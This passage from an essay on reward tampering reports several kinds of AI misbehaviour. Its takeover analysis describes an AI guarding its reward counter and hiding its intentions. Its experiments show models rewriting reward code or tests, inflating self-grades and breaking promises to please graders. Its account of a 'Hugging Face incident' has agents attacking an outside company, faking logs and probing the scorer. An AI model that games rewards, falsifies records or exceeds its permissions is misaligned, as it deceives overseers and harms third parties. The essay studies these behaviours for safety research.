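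$$1+0.99p+(0.99p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99p}.$$

| Chance of losing control at each step | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 |
| None | 100 |

Each tenfold improvement in security is worth less than the one before. But Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that the agent would never stop adding defences, and this follows if it can use energy without giving up anything it values. An AI with a full counter has no other use for energy, so even a tiny gain in security would be reason enough to add more.

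But taking energy from people is risky. Suppose a takeover would remove all further risk if it succeeded and end the AI's control if it failed. An AI that otherwise faces a one-in-10,000 risk at each step should attempt the takeover only if the chance of failure is below about 1%. If it faces a one-in-100 risk, it should accept an almost 50% chance of failure. A bounded reward therefore makes a secure AI cautious, but an AI that expects the engineers to switch it off soon has much less to lose.

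How far the AI looks ahead also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its value in 69 steps. That is nearly six years if a step lasts a month. If a step lasts a second, it is little more than a minute, and a distant asteroid has almost no effect on the AI's plans. With a discount factor of 0.5, cutting the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the total by only about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness, or myopia, as a possible way to avoid reward tampering, but they have concerns about it.

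*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which doesn't assume that the agent has tampered, argues that agents which maximise their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. It conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when discount factors are close to 1. It doesn't claim to prove that superintelligent AI would behave this way. The paper supports the idea that a far-sighted AI would guard its counter, but leaves open how much it would take from others to do so.

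### An idle machine or a guarded one

Some people expect the opposite, that an AI which could set its own reward would do so and then do nothing else. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on an online forum, asks why a superintelligence would turn the world into paperclips when it could simply increase the number that records its reward. It suggests that such an AI would usually "brick" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach makes a similar claim, which he calls the Lebowski theorem, that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function.

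If they are right, easy tampering might even make AI safer. An AI clever enough to reach its counter would have no reason to become cleverer. Making the counter harder to reach could then do harm, because AIs could become more capable before they reached it.

But developers have commercial reasons to want products that work. If an AI makes itself useless, they will probably block the route it used and try again, even if safety researchers leave the problem alone. After enough repairs, the remaining routes may be open only to an AI that can also defeat its developers, so the valve would at best provide some extra time.

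Whether the AI becomes idle depends on how it values the time after someone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues' work on self-modification includes a utility function that always returns 1. An AI that used this function would value a future in which it is off the same as every other future, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. An AI that adds up the rewards it actually receives gets nothing while it is off, so it has a reason to guard its power supply even after setting its score to the maximum.

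An AI that would go idle after rewriting its counter could still be dangerous before then. While it is deciding whether to rewrite the counter, it still values the future in its old way, so it has the reason Cohen described for preventing a shutdown. It could first create a separate program to protect the counter, and that program would keep running after the original AI had disabled itself. An AI that found its counter before it understood shutdown might not take this precaution. A very short-sighted one might not care what happens later. If its reward were the current in a wire, it might send through as much current as it could and burn itself out.

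Another suggestion is that, instead of building defences, the AI could edit its own forecasts to predict a 100% chance of survival. This looks much easier than seizing a power station, but an AI that judged the edit by its present forecasts would gain nothing from it, because the engineers could still switch it off. It might still make such an edit by accident if it did not recognise that a program it was changing was its own.

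*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a fuller argument for expansion. An AI that wants maximum reward at every step forever has to make sure that nobody turns it off, that its electricity stays on, and that somebody replaces its worn-out parts. Doing this reliably could mean controlling much of human society and its infrastructure. Like Cohen's agent, it would put off tampering until it had a workable plan to secure all this, and meanwhile it would have reason to hide its intentions. A safety valve that depends on tampering would come too late, because the danger would begin before any tampering.

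The AI would need spare parts even if nobody threatened it, but it could get them without taking over the factories. If it kept its counter full and continued to discover drugs, its owners would have a reason to maintain it, at least until they found out about the counter. It would prefer a takeover only if it expected controlling the factories to be safer than this arrangement, after allowing for the risk of the attempt. An AI therefore has the strongest reason to expand if it looks very far ahead, gets no reward after shutdown and expects a takeover to succeed. An AI without these traits might stay idle or only protect the machine it runs on.

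### Rewards of only zero or one

A bounded reward also makes threats more effective. If the AI can write any number it likes into its counter, it can outweigh any fixed punishment with a larger reward. One proposal is therefore to build an AI that cares only about rewards of exactly 0 or 1. Restricting the original reward function to these values would not be enough, since the AI could rewrite it. The restriction has to be in the way the AI makes decisions, so that it treats any other number as 0:

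$$R'=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } R \text{ is } 0 \text{ or } 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a single reward at stake, the AI would then take control only if doing so gave it a better chance of receiving a 1 than leaving the counter alone. Its developers would have to make tampering risky and honest work safe. They could fail by missing tampering or by punishing an AI that had not tampered.

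These aims can conflict. Suppose honest work has a 90% chance of earning a 1 unless the developers wrongly punish the AI, which happens 6% of the time. Honest work then has about an 85% chance of reward. Suppose tampering always works unless the developers detect it, which they do 60% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of reward. The AI therefore works honestly. To protect an innocent AI from false alarms, the developers might roll a die after every alarm and punish the AI only on a six. This raises the chance of reward to 89.1% for honest work but to 90% for tampering, so the AI tampers.

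Keeping the AI away from its reward function can cause a similar conflict. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, might make the reward function harder to seize, but it would also make it harder for the developers to inspect the AI's reasoning and detect an attempt. A very fast AI might seize the counter within milliseconds, before anyone could punish it, and an automatic detector might not recognise what it was doing. The proposal therefore depends on people being able to detect and stop a more capable AI. If the AI can receive a 1 at every step, it also gains by keeping control for longer.

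### A ceiling on the total

A cap on the whole total, rather than on each step, removes more of the incentive to guard the counter. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward of this kind, modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs, which grow over time. It can relieve them by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. The strength of its drive, $D$, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its reward at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

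$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T.$$

Each need starts at 0.5, so $D_0$ is 0.75, and the agent can never earn more than that from relieving its needs, however long the episode lasts. Metoyer also gave the agent a button that set every need to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75 at once. If nothing else earned reward, the agent would then lose nothing by being switched off.

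The agent also earned a separate reward for completing a task in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve the task that earned more than 0.75 in total. An ideal planner would therefore press the button once or twice and still solve the task. But when he trained agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

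The agents with the button did not learn to tamper well either, since their choices stayed close to random. The bound removed the incentive to abandon the task, but it did not stop an easy source of reward from disrupting learning. With a penalty of 0.01 for each press, the agent solved the first task in only 3 of 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.1 restored success in every run.

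## Experiments on learners that can alter their own score

The proofs about planners do not establish what trained systems will do when they can change their own score. Metoyer's button was one test of this, and other researchers have also let learners alter their scores. Why a learner tampers matters as much as how often it does. Earlier training may have taught it a similar trick, it may have discovered tampering on its own, or it may pursue a high score for its own sake.

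### Evolved code and Eurisko

The only computer program Alexander cites comes from a story he had heard. As he tells it on Slate Star Codex, an evolutionary algorithm generated code semi-randomly, scored it with a fitness function, bred the best pieces and mutated the offspring. It ended up with code that hacked the fitness function and set it to "some absurdly high integer".

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes what seems to be the closest documented case. In one experiment, programs earned fitness by producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared, although they were all still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave it and all its peers a perfect score.

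This is reward tampering, because the program destroyed part of the measurement. But it produced a perfect match instead of a huge integer, and there is no evidence that it is the story Alexander heard. It also required no intelligence, since a random change deleted the files. The program's peers got the same perfect score, so selection would not favour its descendants over theirs. Alexander thought that most programs were safe because they were too simple to reach their own reward function. Here the researchers had left part of the function where a random edit could reach it, so claim 2, that a capable enough agent can reach its measure, depends on the layout of the system as well as on the agent's ability.

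Other cases in the collection involve loopholes. A program that was supposed to sort numbers returned an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test that measured how fast they replicated. These stories are in the collection because they were surprising, so they can't show how often evolution produces such results.

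The other early case is Eurisko, the discovery program in which one rule raised its own rating. Lenat calls the rule H59 in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983). It was one of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, and it quickly reached a worth of 999 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues examined it excitedly but could not see what it was doing so well. They then monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

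The journalist George Johnson tells the story slightly differently in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). In his version, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. Johnson had interviewed Lenat and used his paper, so his article is probably not independent confirmation. A better check may now be possible, because a programmer found Eurisko's source code in a public archive in 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports that another user has since run the code with almost no changes, but doesn't report any attempt to reproduce H59.

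In both versions, H59 raised its rating indirectly, by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries, which Eurisko's bookkeeping then counted. It falsified the inputs to its rating, whereas Alexander's AI sets the number directly. H59 also doesn't show that a system wanted a high rating. Eurisko generated many rules and kept those with high ratings, so a rule that happened to collect credit would survive whether or not anything in the program represented a high rating as a goal. Eurisko had no special protection for its own rules either. Another of them was to delete all machine-written rules because they were terrible, and Eurisko happened to pick that rule as one of the first to delete.

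### From flattery to rewriting the reward

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to rewrite its own reward function. Each task in the curriculum left some way to cheat. At the earliest stage, the model could earn reward by repeating the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last task, it could edit a version of its own code to get a much higher reward. The researchers never trained the model on this last task and only observed what it did there after training on the others.

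The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 per 100,000, and hid the tampering seven times. A comparison model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Its true rate is therefore very probably below three per 100,000, which means the curriculum raised the rate by a factor of roughly 45 or more.

The earlier training clearly led the model towards tampering, although the model took the last step on its own. The researchers also made tampering easier by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a hidden scratchpad in which to plan. Without knowing it was in training, it could hardly have considered changing its reward. Anthropic stressed these conditions and made no claim about how the models then in everyday use would behave.

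The study supports claim 2, because the model could find and change its reward function when the code was available. It gives little support to claim 3, that the agent prefers changing the reading to doing the task, because the model left its reward alone more than 99.8% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model changed the code so that its reward was always a perfect 100, and did not tell the user. This fits claim 4, that the agent sets the number to the maximum. The comparison model is some evidence against a strong form of claim 6, because it had no special protection against tampering and still never tampered. But it may not have thought of tampering or been able to do it, in which case a more capable model with the same training could behave differently.

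A rate of one in 730 could matter a great deal if training continued. It is about 60 times the imaginary cancer AI's chance of rewriting its counter before training. If the researchers had trained the model on the last task, it would have had about a 75% chance of tampering at least once in the first 1,000 trials, and training would then have strengthened whatever produced the tampering. They did not, so the study shows how tampering might start but not how far it would spread.

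Anthropic also tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model to be harmless made no significant difference. Training it not to flatter reduced tampering substantially, which suggests that the two behaviours were related, but the model still tampered more often than the comparison model.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the experimental evidence on reward hacking as a weak positive signal. It finds the curriculum result striking but points out that such artificial training conditions may not arise naturally. That is a fair objection to using the rate as a forecast, but a weaker one to the basic finding that a model can go from one kind of cheating to another without training on the second.

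### A model that grades its own work

Anthropic's model had to notice the code and edit it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed this difficulty by letting the model write its own reward. They first proved that an ideal agent would take advantage of such an arrangement. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most $r$, which is below 1, and the agent can always manipulate the measurement to get exactly 1. Let $Q$ be the expected total of discounted rewards from taking an action now and acting in the best way afterwards. Then

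$$Q(\text{manipulate})-Q(\text{work})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r.$$

The first fraction is the value of receiving 1 at every step forever. The bracket is the most an agent can get if it works for one step and then receives 1 forever. If honest work earns 0.6, manipulating is better by at least 0.4, whatever the discount factor. Because manipulation here takes no time and carries no risk, even an agent that maximizes only its next reward will choose it.

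Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, a standard measure, scored the summaries by comparing their wording with that of a reference summary. Each run used a simple policy-gradient method and lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

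The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model answered and its reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, its grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

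On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. So about 60% of the inflation would have occurred without any incentive.

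Overconfidence may not account for all of that 0.55. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so a model's score of 0.7 for such a summary may be reasonable on a different scale. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two conditions, which is the stronger part of the experiment.

Inflation in the selfgrade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where the model is less likely to expect a good score from honest work. A simpler possibility is that the difference between tasks reflects how well the models did them more than how inclined they were to cheat. Inflation can't be larger than the distance between the true score and 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it always gives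 itself full marks.

The experiment is good evidence for one version of claim 1. When training rewarded only the reading, the models learned to improve the reading and neglected the task. It is a poor test of claim 3, because the models did not have to choose between honest work and manipulation. In the selfgrade condition, a better summary brought no extra reward unless the model also gave it a higher grade, and the model could give that grade to any summary. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers added nothing to the reward in that condition, so Mistral may just have kept a skill it already had.

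The experiment also doesn't show that either model valued a high score. According to Turner, training may have produced only a habit of writing high grades. Researchers could test whether a model has a habit or a goal by changing the rule after training, for example by rewarding low grades and telling the model so. A model that pursued reward would switch at once, while one with only the habit would keep writing high grades at first.

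### When rewriting the test pays

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Alexander's story. A language model learned to write code through reinforcement learning. A test program scored each solution, but the model could edit that program. It learned to replace the real checks with statements that always passed, which earned it a high reward whether or not its code worked.

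In this experiment, the model could also have earned reward honestly, by writing correct code that passed the original checks. The result therefore bears on claim 3 more directly than the self-grading experiment does. But training rewarded every successful edit, so the model did not have to work out in advance that editing would earn reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* doesn't present the set-up as typical. It gave the model access to the tests to make reward hacking easy to study, and points out that it would be simpler for developers to withhold permission to change them.

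Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined reward hacking in production training, which developers use for the models they release. Højmark and colleagues cite it among the evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in the training. They interpret this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. The curriculum study had found that small cheats could lead to tampering, and this work suggests that the effects of cheating can also spread to situations where there is no score to cheat on. If so, a badly protected measure could cause harm even if the AI never reached the later stages of Alexander's story.

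### Whose approval the model follows

Counting how often a model tampers doesn't show why it does so, so Højmark and colleagues tested why by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the model's users or developers want the opposite. The other copy's documents swap which behaviour is rewarded and which is wanted. If each copy then behaves in the way it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

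Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. Models recognised such tests in some transcripts. One said that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward while behaving exactly like a model that was not. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI systems behave, because a model might imitate the AI systems it had read about.

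Telling a model only about the grader does not work either, because the model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw similar reasoning in a test model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law supposedly required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Putting the grader in conflict with another authority rules out this explanation. The method then correctly identified whom each of three test models had been built to please, whether that was the grader, the users or the leadership.

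The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some tests concerned matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. A better ability to absorb documents therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the trend, because it should have strengthened the later versions' response to every authority.

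In another test, with more at stake, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise. The last column gives the factor by which believing that the grader rewards completion, rather than honesty, multiplies the odds of a broken promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Odds multiplied by |
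|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so it had apparently been acting all along as if completing the task was what counted. It became honest only after reading documents that said the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to complete the task.

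This is the best experimental evidence for claim 1 in a large model, since the late version's behavior depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. It does not directly test claims 2 and 3, because the model was choosing how to behave under a grader, not whether to change it. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, both early and late versions looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of samples. Reading the grader is a step towards tampering, but it can also just be a way to find out what the task requires.

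The written reasoning of these models does not always show what they are doing. In the same evaluations, the two versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contain such an action without any mention of the grader, and researchers who looked only for models that openly discuss their reward would have missed them.

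Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model. So training on one kind of cheating made the model much more responsive to the grader in general. This agrees with the curriculum study and makes it less likely that such training produces only a narrow habit.

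The measurement still doesn't show that the model pursues approval as an end, because a model might also please the grader to avoid retraining. None of these experiments meets Turner's 70% standard for changing his mind. Anthropic's model had no training on tampering itself, but it interfered with its reward in only about 0.14% of trials. The self-grading models and the model that rewrote its tests had practised tampering in training. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time, but it did not tamper with the reward signal.

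### More capable models and larger numbers

If Alexander is right that tampering appears as capability grows, larger models should tamper more than smaller ones with the same training, but these experiments hardly test that prediction. Africa and Ting's two models are about the same size, and Anthropic's summary compares models with different training. The o3 results come closest because later versions had more reinforcement learning, but their capability and their practice at pleasing graders increased together. Africa and Ting expect that larger models might either resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

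There is even less evidence on claim 5, that the AI would seek memory for higher numbers, because the scores had ceilings. Eurisko's ratings stopped at 1,000, the self-assigned grades stopped at 1, and a program can do no better than pass every test. AIXIjs let its planner write a much larger number, but that number was also fixed. A simple experiment could test the claim more directly by letting a model enter a score of any length and recording whether it stops at a plausible figure, fills the available space with nines or requests more space. Researchers would have to avoid rewarding longer numbers during training, or the model would only be repeating what it had learned.

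## What frontier AI systems have done to their own scores

The most capable AI systems often cheat on tests. Developers and outside evaluators have mostly noticed this while measuring something else, such as how well a model writes software or finds security flaws. This evidence is less controlled than evidence from an experiment, but it comes from far more capable systems than the small models that graded their own work.

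In training, the score is the reward and changes the network, but in an evaluation people only record it. A model that cheats in an evaluation therefore gets no reward, though it may cheat because cheating earned reward in training.

### Cheating despite instructions

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, published a report on reward hacking in June 2025. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR found reward hacking increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. METR also found that the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request evidently did not stop the cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small independent check on LessWrong, compared five models and found that OpenAI's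 o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

Newer models seem to pay more attention to such instructions. Anthropic gave its models impossible tasks, where the only honest result is to report failure. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the share of attempts in which each model cheated. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model.)

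| Impossible task | Model | No instruction about hacking | Instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

On the computer tasks, the instruction did not lower Opus 4.6's rate, but it cut Mythos Preview's by more than two thirds. Mythos Preview still cheated on one in five impossible coding problems after being told not to.

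*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted rule-breaking as 14.1%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert.

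Alexander expected reward hacking to appear only at or above the human level. These models already do it, though they may fall short of that level in many ways, so he probably set the threshold too high. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. But it compared only a handful of recent models, and a trend could still appear over a wider range.

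### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, cheating made METR's estimate of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model itself runs.

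Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the model passes 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is below 32 hours. If they count cheating as success, it passes 70%, so its horizon is above 32 hours. If they discard the four attempts where it cheated, it passes three of the remaining six, so its horizon is 32 hours.

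For Sol, the three methods gave very different answers, as METR (2026) reported.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

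METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest comes from counting every task on which Sol cheated as a failure, and the highest from counting them all as successes, but cheating on a task doesn't show whether Sol could have solved it legitimately. METR therefore relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

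This is a real case of a measure inflated by the system it measures, and on the usual test setup METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model. But Sol was trying to pass individual tasks. It didn't edit its time horizon, and nothing suggests that it was trying to raise it. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Both methods took information from the grading system without changing the grading rule, so they are reward hacking without a change to the reward function. The inflated horizon would also have been partly METR's doing, since it depends on METR counting those passes.

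### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, a group of OpenAI's agents went much further. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research.

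AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that was running with reduced safeguards and that the company never meant to release.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the intended weakness. They could have submitted the flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained them. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this. The agents spent days looking for ways to satisfy that check, and OpenAI says that this did not improve their scores.

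METR judged that the attack seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating and calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes how much the agents reasoned about the grader. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer may be preparing to interfere with it, whereas stealing an answer leaves the scoring alone. METR's explanation fits the agents' situation better, because many were already confident that their task was impossible and had no reason to expect a genuine solution to exist.

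The agents' wider plans also support METR's account. The agents looked for ways to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% faked some entries. All the faking METR saw was small in scale and mostly done to test the technique. By 13 July, when METR's investigation period ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

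This was attempted reward tampering in the broad sense, since the agents were trying to falsify the scorer's input. It is closer to Alexander's story than anything Sol did in June. But it happened in an evaluation, so even complete success would have changed only the test results, not the number used to train the network.

The closest cases in training come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its submission and received a positive reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. Both agents raised their training reward by means that OpenAI had not intended, but neither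 rewrote the rule that computed it. OpenAI names manipulation of the grading infrastructure as a known form of reward hacking, but these examples are of a different kind.

### Habit, persistence or interest in the score

OpenAI's explanation starts with training. It reviewed the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, and found that attempts to probe the computer systems around them became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training rewarded some of these attempts, and the model behaved the same way in July. On this account, the agents could have acted from habits that training had rewarded, without any interest in reward itself.

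Habits of this kind can be arbitrary. MIRI's report describes how OpenAI trained a model using a reward model, a second AI that scores outputs. The reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used that model's outputs to train later models, and several became fixated on goblins. The training can explain this fixation even if the models never thought about their scores.

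The agents' long search after they had found their flags is harder to explain in this way. If they had simply been in the habit of getting the flag by any available means, they would have stopped once they had it. They continued because of a false belief about the scorer, which fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. In a much smaller example from the same study, a model was asked for a random odd number, alongside a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

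But the agents do not seem to have cared only about their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. A system that cared only about its own reward should refuse. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because the organisers looked for agents that had nearly used up their working budget or that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, but a selfish system would still have had no reason to help. OpenAI suspects that the agents had learned to cooperate from training in which models work together on shared tasks.

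Impossible tasks played a large part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that tamper whenever it raises their expected score would show this pattern, because if honest work earns nothing and failure brings no extra penalty, any chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. Plain persistence would also produce it, because agents kept working for longer on unsolvable tasks, and OpenAI found that those using more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

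The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm an outside company, until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. METR found that more than 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it, often because they were generally inclined to help their peers. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A fixed desire for a high score should not depend that heavily on the instructions, unless the new instructions also changed what the agents expected to earn.

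Asking a model about its motives may not establish what they are. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding because the test asks them to hack. Researchers would like to use honesty tests to find out whether a model wants reward as an end or as a means, but *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong essay, reports that almost any mention of reward set off long reasoning about what the testers wanted the model to think they wanted. This reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

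### Seeking more access, but not larger numbers

Claim 5 concerns an AI that takes over other matter to raise its number further. The agents in July acquired resources that nobody had given them, including passwords, computing power and administrator access. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own task and collected whatever might be useful to the group.

But the most an agent could get for a task was a pass, so more access could only make the pass more likely. This resembles the argument about a bounded reward, where an AI that can't raise its reward may still go on acquiring things to make sure it receives that reward. The agents already had winning answers and broke into another company because they doubted that the answers would count.

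The resemblance stops there, since no agent is known to have secured a pass and then defended it, and none looked for a way to record a score higher than a pass. Activity on the message board fell on 12 July after a large share of the runs had ended, for reasons METR could not establish. So there is no evidence of what the agents would have done if they had fooled the scorer. Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals in Mythos Preview and no clear case of surprising actions unrelated to the task, according to the *Reward Hacking* notes.

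### Fewer signs of cheating

OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, appears to behave much better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a new test, which the company based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. The improvement was smaller on tasks less like the incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

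In June, METR had said it found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and would probably detect worse tendencies too. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR said, it might become more worried, because they might have learned to hide it. Astra may misbehave less, or it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's ability to recognise tests limits what the results show, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, does not regard the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

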